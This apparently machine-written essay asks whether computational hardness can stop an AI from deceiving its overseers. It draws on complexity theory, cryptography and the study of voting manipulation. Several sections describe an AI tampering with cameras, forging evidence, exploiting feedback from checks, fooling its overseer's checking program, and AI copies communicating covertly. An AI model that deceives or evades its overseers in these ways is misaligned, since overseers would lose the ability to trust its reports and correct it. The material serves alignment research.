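# Can computational hardness be relied on as a barrier against deceptive AI?

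## What is the argument that computational hardness protects against deception?

An AI system can know far more about its own work than the people who check it. Its overseer is the person, team or trusted program that judges its claims and actions from the evidence available. If the AI writes a million lines of code or plans how to run a factory, the overseer will read a small part of the output and run some tests. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, therefore worry that an AI could behave badly while passing every test. Some reply that finding a fake that passes the overseer's checks may take more computing than the AI has. Computer security already depends on this kind of barrier, which stops even a thief with a very fast computer from forging a bank's digital signature.

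Deception here means causing an overseer to believe something false for the system's own ends. An AI that reports a wrong figure has deceived if it knew the right one and hid it to avoid being switched off, but not if it simply miscounted. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, similarly call an AI honest if it accurately reports its beliefs about the world. It is hard to tell from outside whether a system is being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack even the examples they would need to test a detector, which are cases that anyone could confidently label deceptive or honest. This is part of the appeal of a computational barrier, which would work whatever the AI wanted, so the overseer would not need to find out what that was.

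*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. An AI searches over sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each, and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good. Such footage is misleading evidence, because it passes the overseer's checks although the claim it supports, that the diamond is on its pedestal, is false. The hardness argument is about how much computation the AI needs to find a sequence that produces misleading footage.

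### Easy to check, hard to find

Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. With the methods taught in school, doubling the number of digits in two numbers about doubles the steps needed to add them and quadruples the steps needed to multiply them. Both methods run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Theorists usually call such methods efficient, and the class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some efficient method answers.

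NP contains the questions for which a yes answer has a short proof that an efficient method can check. One example is whether some of the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 add up to 9. The selection 4 and 5 proves that the answer is yes, and checking it takes one addition. Finding a selection that works requires a search, and a list of a hundred numbers has 2^100 possible selections, about 10^30. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but no known method is efficient for every list. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different classes, but nobody has proved it.

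An overseer's position closely fits the description of NP. The overseer's whole checking procedure, V, takes a claim c and a piece of evidence e, runs for a limited number of steps, and accepts or rejects. A liar with a false claim c must find some e that V accepts. Testing any one candidate takes little computation, since the overseer has to be able to do it, so the liar faces a search problem of the NP kind. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the same formula for an AI that a human rewards for convincing answers: there is some x, not necessarily true, that the judge H accepts for the question q.

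If P equalled NP, the barrier would vanish in principle. An efficient method for all NP questions could determine whether any acceptable evidence has 0 as its first bit, then do the same for the second bit given the first, and so on, so n answers would give n bits of misleading evidence. The method might still be too slow to use, since one whose steps grow as the hundredth power of the input's size counts as efficient. P ≠ NP would not guarantee the barrier, however. It would mean that no efficient method solves every instance of certain NP problems, but most instances could still be easy, including all those a deceptive AI encounters.

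Hardness also matters only when a false claim could pass the check. A checking procedure is called sound if it rejects false claims no matter what the party making them does. The check in the adding puzzle is completely sound, because a selection passes only if it adds up to 9, so the checker doesn't need hardness. Overseers of AI rarely have checks like that. Footage, test results and written arguments can all have false versions that pass, and the overseer's only protection, if there is any, is the difficulty of finding one.

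Cryptographers need a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so they assume one. They assume that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Computing 61 × 53 = 3233 is quick, but recovering 61 and 53 from 3233 takes longer. If the primes have three hundred digits each, no publicly known method for ordinary computers can recover them from their product in any useful time. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, because inverting such a function is an NP search problem. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP would imply that one-way functions exist.

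Digital signatures use this one-wayness to check evidence. Suppose a signer publishes the number 3233 and the exponent 17, and keeps a second exponent, 2753, secret. Anyone who knew that 3233 is 61 times 53 could work out the secret exponent. To sign the message 65, the signer raises 65 to the power 2753 and takes the remainder on division by 3233, which is 588. Anyone can check the signature with the public numbers, because 588 to the power 17 leaves the remainder 65. Real schemes use much larger numbers and scramble the message first. A camera with a secret key inside it could sign every frame, and an AI would have to forge a signature to insert a frame of its own. The hardness argument is most convincing here. A valid forgery exists, since it is only a number, and a computer can check any candidate almost instantly, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it.

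### Three published forms of the argument

Few of the things an overseer cares about come with a cryptographic signature, which is easy to check but hard to forge. The published versions of the argument depend on finding a similar asymmetry in messier evidence.

One version of the argument relies on the number of checks. Christiano and colleagues describe a vault with many cameras watching each other, so that tampering with all of them at once is hard. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the SmartVault report, proposes hardening the sensors until tampering with them is harder than doing the intended task. A planner looking for good-looking footage would then find it easier to protect the diamond than to tamper with the cameras. The post compares this to human rebellions, saying it is "kind of insane" to imagine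 a modern one that succeeded and left no trace.

If ten checks each catch a forgery nine times out of ten, and they err independently, all ten miss it once in ten billion tries. The same post gives an example from number theory of how independence can fail. The Fermat test for whether n is prime picks a number a below n, computes the remainder of a^n on division by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes. A few composite numbers also pass, but a second random choice of a exposes most of them. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every choice of a. There are infinitely many of these, including 561 (3 × 11 × 17), so repeating the test on 561 a thousand times never reveals that it is composite. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the general problem as unsolved: an AI may make its overseer overconfident by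 supplying many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source.

The researchers who describe this form do not want to depend on it. Christiano and colleagues think it may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they dislike the prospect of people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes a more extreme case, in which an AI covertly builds tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and leave convincing fakes, so that no possible sensor would reveal the change. The post also considers sensors that the overseer keeps secret. These would rely on the AI's ignorance rather than on computational hardness, and the post suggests that the AI might easily deduce where they are.

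A second form of the argument is that lies are hard to keep consistent, because other facts would have to be different if a lie were true. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players see a photograph and a judge does not. One player truthfully says that the picture shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The other has claimed it shows a dog, so has to call the green spot a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each player may reveal one pixel to the judge, which nobody can fake, and sooner or later the liar commits to the wrong colour for a pixel. The researchers played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew how to play, but they left formal experiments for later.

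In this form of the argument, the overseer need not carry out every possible check, as long as the liar cannot predict which ones will be used. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if training compares an AI's answers across randomly chosen situations, a lying AI may have to keep its answers consistent across an exponentially large space of situations, and honest answering could become the computationally easiest policy. However, they suspect that some way of cheating always exists, though they admit that their counterargument is far from watertight. A comment under the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a looser version of the argument. The commenter thinks that even in unpromising cases, such as translation by a system that learned from text in only one language, it might be pretty hard to construct a lie that does not soon contradict itself. This is weak evidence,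 since the commenter offers it only as an instinct.

The third form compares how hard it is to lie with how hard it is for an opponent to refute the lie. In debate, an oversight method that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The method's usefulness depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must defend the whole of a false story, they reason, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. They treat whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes debate rules under which lying is provably harder than refuting a lie, if the work breaks down into steps that a human can judge.

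*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, motivates its approach with the familiar lesson of complexity theory that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. This is a good reason to hope, but it falls short of the central claim. A verifier is given the solution to check, whereas someone refuting a lie must first find the flaw in it, which can also be a hard search.

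### The five premises

These papers therefore compare the work of lying with three different things: the work of doing the task properly, of answering honestly, and of exposing the lie. None of the papers states everything that must be true before an overseer could rely on the barrier. Getting from "some searches are hard" to "this AI cannot mislead its overseer" takes five premises, and the argument fails if any one of them is false.

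1. Misleading evidence is hard to find in at least some cases. P = NP would refute this. Otherwise it is the premise in the best shape, because forging a signature is such a case if the usual cryptographic assumptions hold.

2. It is hard in the cases that arise or that the AI can choose. Signers manufacture hard cases on purpose, by picking large primes at random. Nobody manufactures the questions that come up when an AI reports on a factory, and theorists need a separate notion, average-case hardness, to say that typical instances are hard. Choice makes things worse for the overseer. An AI that can pick its lie will pick a cheap one, and a hundred claims that are hard to fake are little comfort if the next one is easy.

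3. It is hard for this AI, with its methods and computing power, now and later. Cryptographers express hardness as a security level, the work needed for the best known attack. At 128 bits this is about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine doing 10^18 steps a second around ten trillion years. The trouble is in the words "best known". The figure records what people have found so far, and it does not bind an AI that finds a better attack.

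4. There is no cheaper way to mislead. A thief who steals the key has no need to forge the signature. Nor does a signature on a frame establish anything about the diamond: among the failures that Christiano and colleagues list is a camera that works perfectly and points at a moving picture. People are a further weak point, since, as Irving and colleagues note, they tend to judge arguments by what they already believe. Sometimes the liar need not fake anything at all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* recalls Robert Moses, the unelected New York official who drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for them had the true text, and did not realise what it did.

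5. The hardness burdens the liar more than the overseer. A forged signature is hard to make and trivial to reject, which is the ideal arrangement. Nothing guarantees it elsewhere. If the flaw in a long argument is as hard to locate as a prime factor, then hardness shelters the liar. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, acknowledge that earlier debate protocols had this defect: a dishonest AI could force its honest opponent to solve an intractable problem in order to win. Cryptography has always worked in both directions, too. The assumptions that stop a forger also let a sender hide a message from everyone who lacks the key, and an overseer may be among those who lack it.

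## Does hardness in the worst case mean hardness in the cases that arise?

Hardness in the worst case does not by itself mean hardness in the cases that arise. Even if P ≠ NP, most instances of a hard problem could still be easy. Impagliazzo (1995) points out in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that two problems can be equally hard in the worst case even though one of them is quick to solve on most instances that arise in practice.

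### Three strengths of hardness

One useful example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause mentions three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for every problem in NP.

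Worst-case hardness means that every polynomial-time algorithm gives a wrong answer on some inputs. The definition allows these inputs to be arbitrarily rare and to differ from one algorithm to the next. Theorists have proved results of this kind about protein folding, Go and election manipulation, but these results don't establish how hard the problems are for typical proteins, board positions or elections.

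Average-case hardness brings in a distribution D, a rule for drawing random inputs of each size n. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, call a problem intractable on average if there is a polynomial p such that, for every polynomial-time algorithm A,

Pr[A fails on x] ≥ 1/p(n), where x is a random input of size n.

If p(n) is n², every efficient algorithm must fail at least once in ten thousand draws on inputs of size 100. This is a weak barrier to deception, because a deceptive AI might succeed the other 9,999 times.

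Cryptographers need much more from a one-way function f. For every polynomial-time algorithm A and every polynomial p, they require that

Pr[A, given f(x), finds some x′ with f(x′) = f(x)] < 1/p(n), where x is random and n is large enough.

A one-way function must be one that efficient algorithms almost never invert, whereas average-case hardness only requires them to fail occasionally. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains that average-case hardness lies between worst-case hardness and the existence of one-way functions. One-way functions would give NP problems that are hard on average, which would give P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved either converse.

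A small example from their 2005 paper shows that a function can be hard to invert in the worst case but easy to invert on almost all inputs. Let f take a 3-SAT formula and an assignment, and output the formula with one extra bit, which is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Inverting f when the bit is 1 means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula, so no efficient method inverts f on every output unless P = NP. But random inputs almost never produce a 1. A random assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and satisfies a hundred of them about once in 630,000 tries. Nearly every output therefore has a 0, and any assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula inverts it, so the worst-case hardness of f provides no protection.

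Cryptographers also need the person who sets the problem to know the answer. A bank could not sign with a hard formula it had picked at random, because it couldn't solve the formula either. With a one-way function, the bank picks x, publishes f(x) and keeps x secret, so it has both a hard problem and the solution.

### One problem, easy and hard

Random 3-SAT shows how much the distribution matters. A random formula has m clauses about n variables, with the variables and their required values chosen at random. Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so on average 2^n × (7/8)^m assignments satisfy every clause. That number drops below 1 when there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable, and much denser formulas almost certainly have no solution. The switch from solvable to unsolvable comes earlier, at about 4.267 clauses per variable according to methods from statistical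 physics. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) proves that at 4.268 the chance of a solution goes to zero as n grows. The best lower bound on the threshold is only 3.52.

The work needed to solve a formula also changes with the number of clauses per variable. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) reports how often a standard solver had to guess a value on random formulas with 75 variables. The median count was low for sparse formulas, peaked near 4.26 clauses per variable and fell again beyond that. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) reported the same pattern. Sparse formulas are easier because they have many solutions, and dense ones because a few guesses soon lead to a contradiction. Near the peak, a wrong guess may not lead to a contradiction until much later.

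Guessing that a dense formula has no solution is nearly always right, but proving it can be hard. Bogdanov and Trevisan report that the best known efficient method for such proofs needs more than about n^1.5 clauses. For 10,000 variables, that is a million clauses, or a hundred per variable. Between the threshold and that point, the kind of proof that standard solvers construct grows exponentially with n. An overseer who must rule out every misleading piece of evidence may therefore face a hard problem, even where it would be easy to guess correctly that there is none.

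### Levin's theory

The mean number of steps is an unreliable measure of whether a problem is easy on average, because it can go from polynomial to exponential when the algorithm moves to a slower machine. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input of n bits except one, on which it takes 2^n. There are 2^n inputs, so the slow one adds only one step to the mean. On a machine that needs the square of the number of steps, that input takes 4^n steps and adds 2^n to the mean, even though it is still the only slow input.

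Leonid Levin avoided this in 1986 by allowing an algorithm to take very long on some inputs, provided they are correspondingly rare. In an equivalent form of his definition, an algorithm is efficient on average if there are a polynomial p and a number ε > 0 such that, for every T, it takes more than T steps on a random input of length n with probability at most p(n)/T^ε. Impagliazzo interprets this as a contest between someone who poses problems and someone who solves them. A poser who draws inputs at random needs about T^ε/p(n) draws to find one that takes the solver more than T steps, so the poser's advantage is at most polynomial.

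Levin also found an average-case counterpart of the NP-complete problems. The task is to decide whether a program that is allowed to guess can accept a given input within t steps, where both program and input are roughly uniform random strings. Impagliazzo and Levin later proved that if this problem is easy on average, so is every NP problem under every samplable distribution, meaning one that an efficient program can generate from random bits.

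Without that limit on distributions, average-case theory would reduce to worst-case theory. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a distribution that favours inputs with short descriptions, and that no efficient program could sample from. If an algorithm fails on some input of length n, then "the first input of length n on which this algorithm fails" is a short description of such an input, so the algorithm fails often under this distribution.

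Levin's complete problem is artificial. Nobody has shown that random 3-SAT is hard on average, even assuming that some NP problem is, and 3-SAT is much easier to define precisely than the task of faking a factory's records.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo sorted the possible answers into five worlds and illustrated them with a story about Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss in front of the class. Grouse needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can present afterwards. An overseer who makes a cryptographic key is in Grouse's position, and an AI trying to forge a signature is in Gauss's.

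In Algorithmica, P = NP or something nearly as good holds. With an efficient method for NP problems, Gauss can answer anything Grouse asks, and a liar can find whatever misleading evidence exists. Signatures would be worthless, and people would have to prove their identity by physical measurements. The overseer would also gain something, because the same method would find flaws in arguments when those flaws are easy to check once someone points them out. But the liar would have the advantage wherever the checks themselves accept false evidence.

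Heuristica is the world where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average under every samplable distribution. Hard instances exist, but finding them is intractable. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day. An overseer who needs keys is no better off than in Algorithmica, and might be worse off when checking the AI's work, because the results of a long search may not be typical. Impagliazzo's example is circuit design. An engineer in Heuristica could verify most circuits, but wants the smallest one that does the job, which could be one of the rare circuits on which verification fails. An overseer would face the same difficulty with a heavily optimised plan from an AI.

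Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of the five. It has problems that are hard on average but no one-way functions, so Grouse can pose problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. If Grouse used a program that turns random bits into a problem with a known solution, Gauss could work back from the problem to the random bits, and from them to the solution, because there are no one-way functions to stop him. An overseer in Pessiland could not sign a camera's frames. A liar might still run into hard searches, but only where they happened to occur. The overseer would, however, have a general method for learning to predict an unknown program from its behaviour on inputs from a samplable distribution. This would reveal a lot about how an AI usually acts, but little about what it does on inputs outside that distribution. An AI could also use the method to predict its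 overseer.

One-way functions exist in Minicrypt, so Grouse can finally set a problem that he can answer and Gauss can't. The overseer can sign frames and authenticate messages, but copies of an AI that share a secret in advance can also exchange messages that nobody else can read. In Cryptomania, Grouse and a favourite student can talk openly in class and settle on a problem that both can answer and Gauss can't. Two AIs could likewise agree on a secret while their overseer read every word, so they wouldn't need to share one in advance.

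Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world, though he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". He also assumed that everyone knows every algorithm that exists. An AI might know an algorithm that its overseer doesn't, which would in effect put the two in different worlds.

Researchers have not yet excluded even Heuristica. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, study an easier goal. They suppose that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a larger class that includes NP and problems like circuit minimisation, is easy on average, and ask whether every problem in it must then be easy in the worst case, which is also an open question. The best result, which Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021, gives worst-case algorithms that take 2^(n/log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent,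 which is faster than 2^n but still far slower than polynomial time.

### Problems that are as hard on average as at their worst

For a few problems, anyone who can solve a small share of the instances can solve them all. An argument that shows this is called a worst-case to average-case reduction. Take the toy signature scheme with the public numbers 3233 and 17, in which the signature of 65 is 588. Suppose a forger can sign one message in a hundred, but not 65. The forger picks a random r, multiplies 65 by r^17 and takes the remainder on division by 3233, which gives a random new message. With r = 2, the new message is 725 and its signature is 1176. Dividing that signature by r gives 588, the signature of 65. The forger can expect to find a new message they can sign after about a hundred choices of r, so no message in this scheme is much safer than the rest.

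This reduction covers all messages under one key but doesn't show that the key is secure. Cai and Cusick (1999) note that even if someone proved factoring hard, users of such a scheme would have no guarantee that their own number was hard to factor.

In 1996, Miklós Ajtai found a way to give that kind of guarantee using lattices. A lattice is the regular grid of points reached by taking whole-number steps along fixed vectors. In two dimensions it is easy to find the shortest step between grid points, but in hundreds of dimensions nobody knows an efficient way. Ajtai described a family of random lattices and proved that a method for finding short vectors in them, even one that works only half the time, would yield a method for approximating the shortest vector's length in every lattice. If that approximation is hard for any lattice, finding short vectors in the random ones is hard too. *Generating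 Hard Instances of the Short Basis Problem*, a later paper by Ajtai, shows how to generate such lattices together with a full set of short vectors that describes the grid, so whoever sets the problem can also know the answer.

Regev (2005), in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, proved a similar result for a problem about equations. The solver gets many linear equations in a secret list of numbers, each with a small random error, and must recover the list. School algebra would be enough if there were no errors, but each step of the algebra adds the errors together until they swamp the answer. Regev proved that random instances are hard if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers in the worst case. Peikert (2009), in *Public-Key Cryptosystems from the Worst-Case Shortest Vector Problem*, based public-key encryption on worst-case lattice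 hardness without assuming that the lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

These guarantees still depend on the unproved assumption that certain lattice approximation problems are hard in the worst case. Unlike 3-SAT, those problems are probably not NP-complete, because both their yes and no answers have short proofs, and theorists doubt that any NP-complete problem has this property. A guarantee based on 3-SAT would be better, because it would need only P ≠ NP (or the slightly stronger assumption that no efficient randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT). But a 2005 theorem by Bogdanov and Trevisan suggests that a large class of attempts to build one will fail. If a reduction from an NP-complete problem fixed all its questions to the average-case solver before seeing any answer, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

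The proof uses an idea from Feigenbaum and Fortnow for catching a liar. Suppose such a reduction existed, and an untrusted prover wanted to convince a verifier that a formula had no solution. The verifier runs the reduction many times and sends the prover all the questions. The prover must give a short proof for each yes, so it can lie only by answering no when the truth is yes. But the verifier knows roughly what share of the answers should be yes, and more than a few lies would make the count too low. With enough runs, at least one is free of lies, and the verifier can trust its result. Formulas without solutions would then have short, checkable proofs, and the collapse follows. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the argument to reductions whose questions depend on the formula in arbitrary ways.

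The theorem doesn't apply to Ajtai's reductions because their later questions depend on earlier answers, and because they don't start from an NP-complete problem. Ilango and Lombardi try a different approach using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but its text reveals little. They need worst-case assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP.

### The lock with forty dials

None of these theorems is about how rare the solutions are, and rarity is easy to mistake for hardness. Suppose a lock has 40 dials, each with two positions, and only one of the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) settings opens it. If the lock only opens or stays shut, an intruder who tries a wrong setting learns only that it is wrong. If each dial clicks when it is in the right position, the intruder can set them one at a time and open the lock in at most 40 changes, even though the winning setting is just as rare.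 Even with weaker feedback, such as one click for each correct block of ten dials, the intruder needs at most 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tries.

The same mistake is easy to make with sensors. The one-in-ten-billion chance of getting past ten independent checks applies to a forger who guesses blindly. A forger who learns which check caught the last attempt can fix that part, keep the rest and try again. An AI could get this feedback from its training scores or from its own model of how the overseer judges. Cryptographers design their functions so that a nearly correct key looks no better than a completely wrong one, but nobody has designed camera footage or written arguments to have that property.

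Feedback doesn't always lead to the answer. A 3-SAT solver can count the clauses that its current assignment breaks and change one variable at a time to lower the count. According to *Survey propagation*, a paper that applies statistical physics to the problem, simple searches like this find solutions fairly easily when there are few clauses. Closer to the threshold, they tend to get stuck at assignments where changing any single variable raises the count.

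### Who picks the instance?

Average-case hardness depends on how instances are chosen, so an overseer has to ask who chooses them. Sometimes nature does, as when a factory happens to produce confusing sensor readings. Impagliazzo remarks that real life is presumably not so hostile as to solve intractable problems just to give people trouble, but if so, there is also no reason to expect the forger's problem to be hard in these cases. If one-way functions exist, an overseer who chooses the instances can generate keys that are almost always hard to break. The overseer can choose test questions as well as keys, but not the claims that the AI makes.

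A deceiver can make a method that works very well on average useless. Suppose a checker has to decide whether formulas with 75 variables and 750 clauses have a solution. If the formulas are random, it can answer no every time without reading them and be wrong less than once in 10^20. But a deceiver can choose an assignment first and use only clauses that it satisfies, so that every formula has a solution and the checker is always wrong.

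Better checkers have the same weakness in principle. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, whom Goldberg and colleagues cite, proved that if no efficient randomised algorithm solves every NP problem in the worst case, then each efficient algorithm has a samplable distribution on which it errs often. An AI that knew its overseer's checking program might therefore be able to generate a stream of cases that the program gets wrong. An overseer who knew the AI's search method could try the same thing against the AI. However, the hard distribution can depend on the algorithm, so an AI that switched methods might find those cases easy.

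## Have problems proved hard in the worst case stayed hard in practice?

Research on voting provides the longest record of what happens after someone proves a form of dishonesty computationally hard. In 1989 three researchers suggested that some voting rules might be safe from strategic lying because a useful lie would take too long to compute, and others have been testing the idea since. Protein folding and Go are also hard in the worst case, and learned systems now do very well at both.

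### Voting rules that resist lying

A voter manipulates an election by submitting a false ranking of the candidates to get a result they prefer. Faliszewski and Procaccia, in *AI's War on Manipulation*, give an example with three candidates, L, B and U, where each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second. The honest rankings are L, B, U for 104 voters, B, L, U for 98 and U, B, L for 7, so B wins with 307 points to L's 306. If two of L's supporters falsely put B last, L wins. But if all of L's supporters put B last and all of B's supporters put L last, U wins with 216 points, although nearly everyone likes U least.

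The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, states that under any rule for picking one winner from three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, unless one voter dictates the result or some candidate can never win. A voter who lies this way is in much the same position as a liar facing an overseer, with the voting rule as the check and the false ballot as the evidence.

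Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, asked how long it takes a manipulator who knows every other ballot to find a false ballot that makes their favourite win. Under many familiar voting rules, it can be found quickly. The manipulator puts their favourite first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without stopping the favourite from winning. If no remaining candidate can fill a place, then no ballot will make the favourite win.

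This method fails for a rule called second-order Copeland, which resembles tie-breaks that chess federations have used. A candidate scores a point for each rival they beat in a head-to-head majority vote, and ties go to the candidate whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. Helping one candidate also helps everyone who has beaten that candidate, so a ballot's side effects are hard to foresee.

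Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is NP-complete by encoding a version of 3-SAT as an election. Each variable becomes a pair of tied candidates, standing for "A is true" and "A is false", and the manipulator's ballot decides which one beats the other. The losing candidate's statement counts as true. Each clause becomes a rival who has already beaten the three candidates named in it and catches up with the manipulator's favourite only if all three beat their partners. The favourite therefore wins the election outright exactly when every clause contains a true statement. Anyone who could always find the right ballot could solve 3-SAT.

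These elections are very different from real ones. A formula with a hundred clauses becomes an election with 3,252 candidates and, using the paper's method, more than ten million voters.

Bartholdi and Orlin extended the result in 1991 to the single transferable vote (STV), which Australia uses for its House of Representatives and Ireland for its presidency. To fill one seat, officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places and transfer that candidate's ballots to the voters' next choices, until one candidate has a majority. The theorem applies only when the number of candidates can grow without limit. With five candidates, a manipulator can try all 120 possible rankings.

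Bartholdi and colleagues wanted a voting rule that was dependably hard to abuse, as a good cipher is, but thought that proving a rule met this standard was beyond the complexity theory of the time. They also acknowledged that real elections might be too small for the hardness to matter, that real preferences might have a structure that makes lying easy, and that someone might find a shortcut that usually works.

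### How often does manipulation succeed?

Later researchers found shortcuts. *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) describes one that a group of manipulators can use with any voting rule. The group picks arbitrary ballots and notes who wins. Then, for each other candidate, every member ranks that candidate first and the original winner last, and the group checks whether the winner changes. With m candidates, this takes at most m counts of the votes.

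The shortcut always succeeds under two conditions. The group's ballots must be able to produce exactly two different winners, and the original winner must lose whenever the whole group ranks them last and another possible winner first. So if most manipulable elections under a voting rule meet both conditions, manipulating that rule cannot usually be hard.

Conitzer and Sandholm tested eight voting rules on simulated elections that a manipulator could change. With three candidates, one manipulator and voters whose rankings were noisy copies of a common ranking, the share of these elections that met both conditions approached 100 per cent as the number of voters grew. With random votes, the share still exceeded 70 per cent for every rule. STV did worse with five candidates, though probably in part because the test for it was crude. Faliszewski and Procaccia consider the two-winner condition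 more controversial than the other, and point out that the simulations covered few candidates and particular kinds of electorate.

Designers can add hardness to a voting rule artificially. Conitzer and Sandholm mention a rule that counts a ballot only if it contains the solution to a hard factoring problem, but honest voters would have to solve the problem too. A rule could also make the winner hard to compute, but officials would still need a method that was fast in practice, and manipulators could use the same one. An overseer has this problem with any quick check that the AI can copy, because the AI can rehearse against it.

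The shortcut depends on conditions that an unusual rule might not meet. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan took a more general approach in 2008, asking how often a random lie helps. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011), the full treatment, assumes that every voter's ranking is uniformly random and that a random voter then replaces theirs with another random one. If the rule treats all candidates alike and differs from every dictatorship on at least a share ε of possible elections, the lie helps the voter with probability at least a constant times ε²/n, where n is the number of voters. This doesn't settle whether finding a lie is hard, since three candidates can be ranked in only six ways.

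*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended the theorem to four or more candidates, where the number of possible rankings can become very large. In this version, the random lie shuffles four neighbouring candidates on one ballot. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed the requirement that the rule treat candidates alike, and measured ε as the distance to the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate.

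| Theorem | Candidates (m) | Must the rule treat candidates alike? | Chance that a random lie helps is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | yes | constant × ε²/n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | yes | ε²/(10⁹ n⁴ m³⁴) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | no | ε¹⁵/(10⁴¹ n⁶⁸ m¹⁶⁷) |

All three bounds shrink only polynomially as elections grow, so when votes are random, no rule far from the exceptions can make useful lies exponentially rare. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational hardness cannot hide manipulation completely.

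At the size of a real election, though, the guarantees are almost useless. With 100 voters, five candidates and ε = 0.1, the second bound is about 10⁻⁴³, less than the chance of guessing a 128-bit key at the first attempt, and the third is about 10⁻³⁰⁹. Mossel and Rácz state that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to improve them, so the true chances may be far higher. But with 100 voters, a proof that lying is "easy" in the polynomial sense is of as little practical help to a manipulator as a proof of NP-hardness is to the officials.

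Experiments are more informative about particular sizes. For *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) wrote a program that either found a ballot that would make a chosen candidate win under STV or proved that none existed. With 128 candidates and 128 random voters, it took an average of three minutes on an ordinary computer, compared with nearly two hours for an earlier method. The best proven upper limit on the earlier method's work grows as 1.62^m, where m is the number of candidates, and exceeds 10²⁶ for 128 candidates. With the number of voters fixed, Walsh found that the work grew as about 1.008^m, so going from 64 candidates to 128 added only about two-thirds.

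Computing time rose faster when the number of voters grew along with the number of candidates, from three seconds with 64 of each to three minutes with 128. But one ballot rarely changes the result when there are many voters, so in most of the harder searches no false ballot would have worked. Walsh also sampled real votes, including those of a university hiring committee and of ten teams of scientists who had ranked 32 trajectories for a NASA spacecraft. In almost all of the millions of elections in the study, it was easy either to find a successful manipulation or to prove that none existed. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) conjectures that this may hold for every STV election with up to a hundred voters and candidates.

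Groups of manipulators show a similar pattern. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh describe a theorem that covers a very large class of voting rules, under some assumptions about how people vote. With n voters, a coalition's chance of being able to change the result goes to zero if its size grows more slowly than n^p for some p below 1/2, and to one if it grows faster than n^p for some p above 1/2. The theorem leaves open only the cases where the coalition's size is near the square root of n, which is about a thousand people in an electorate of a million.

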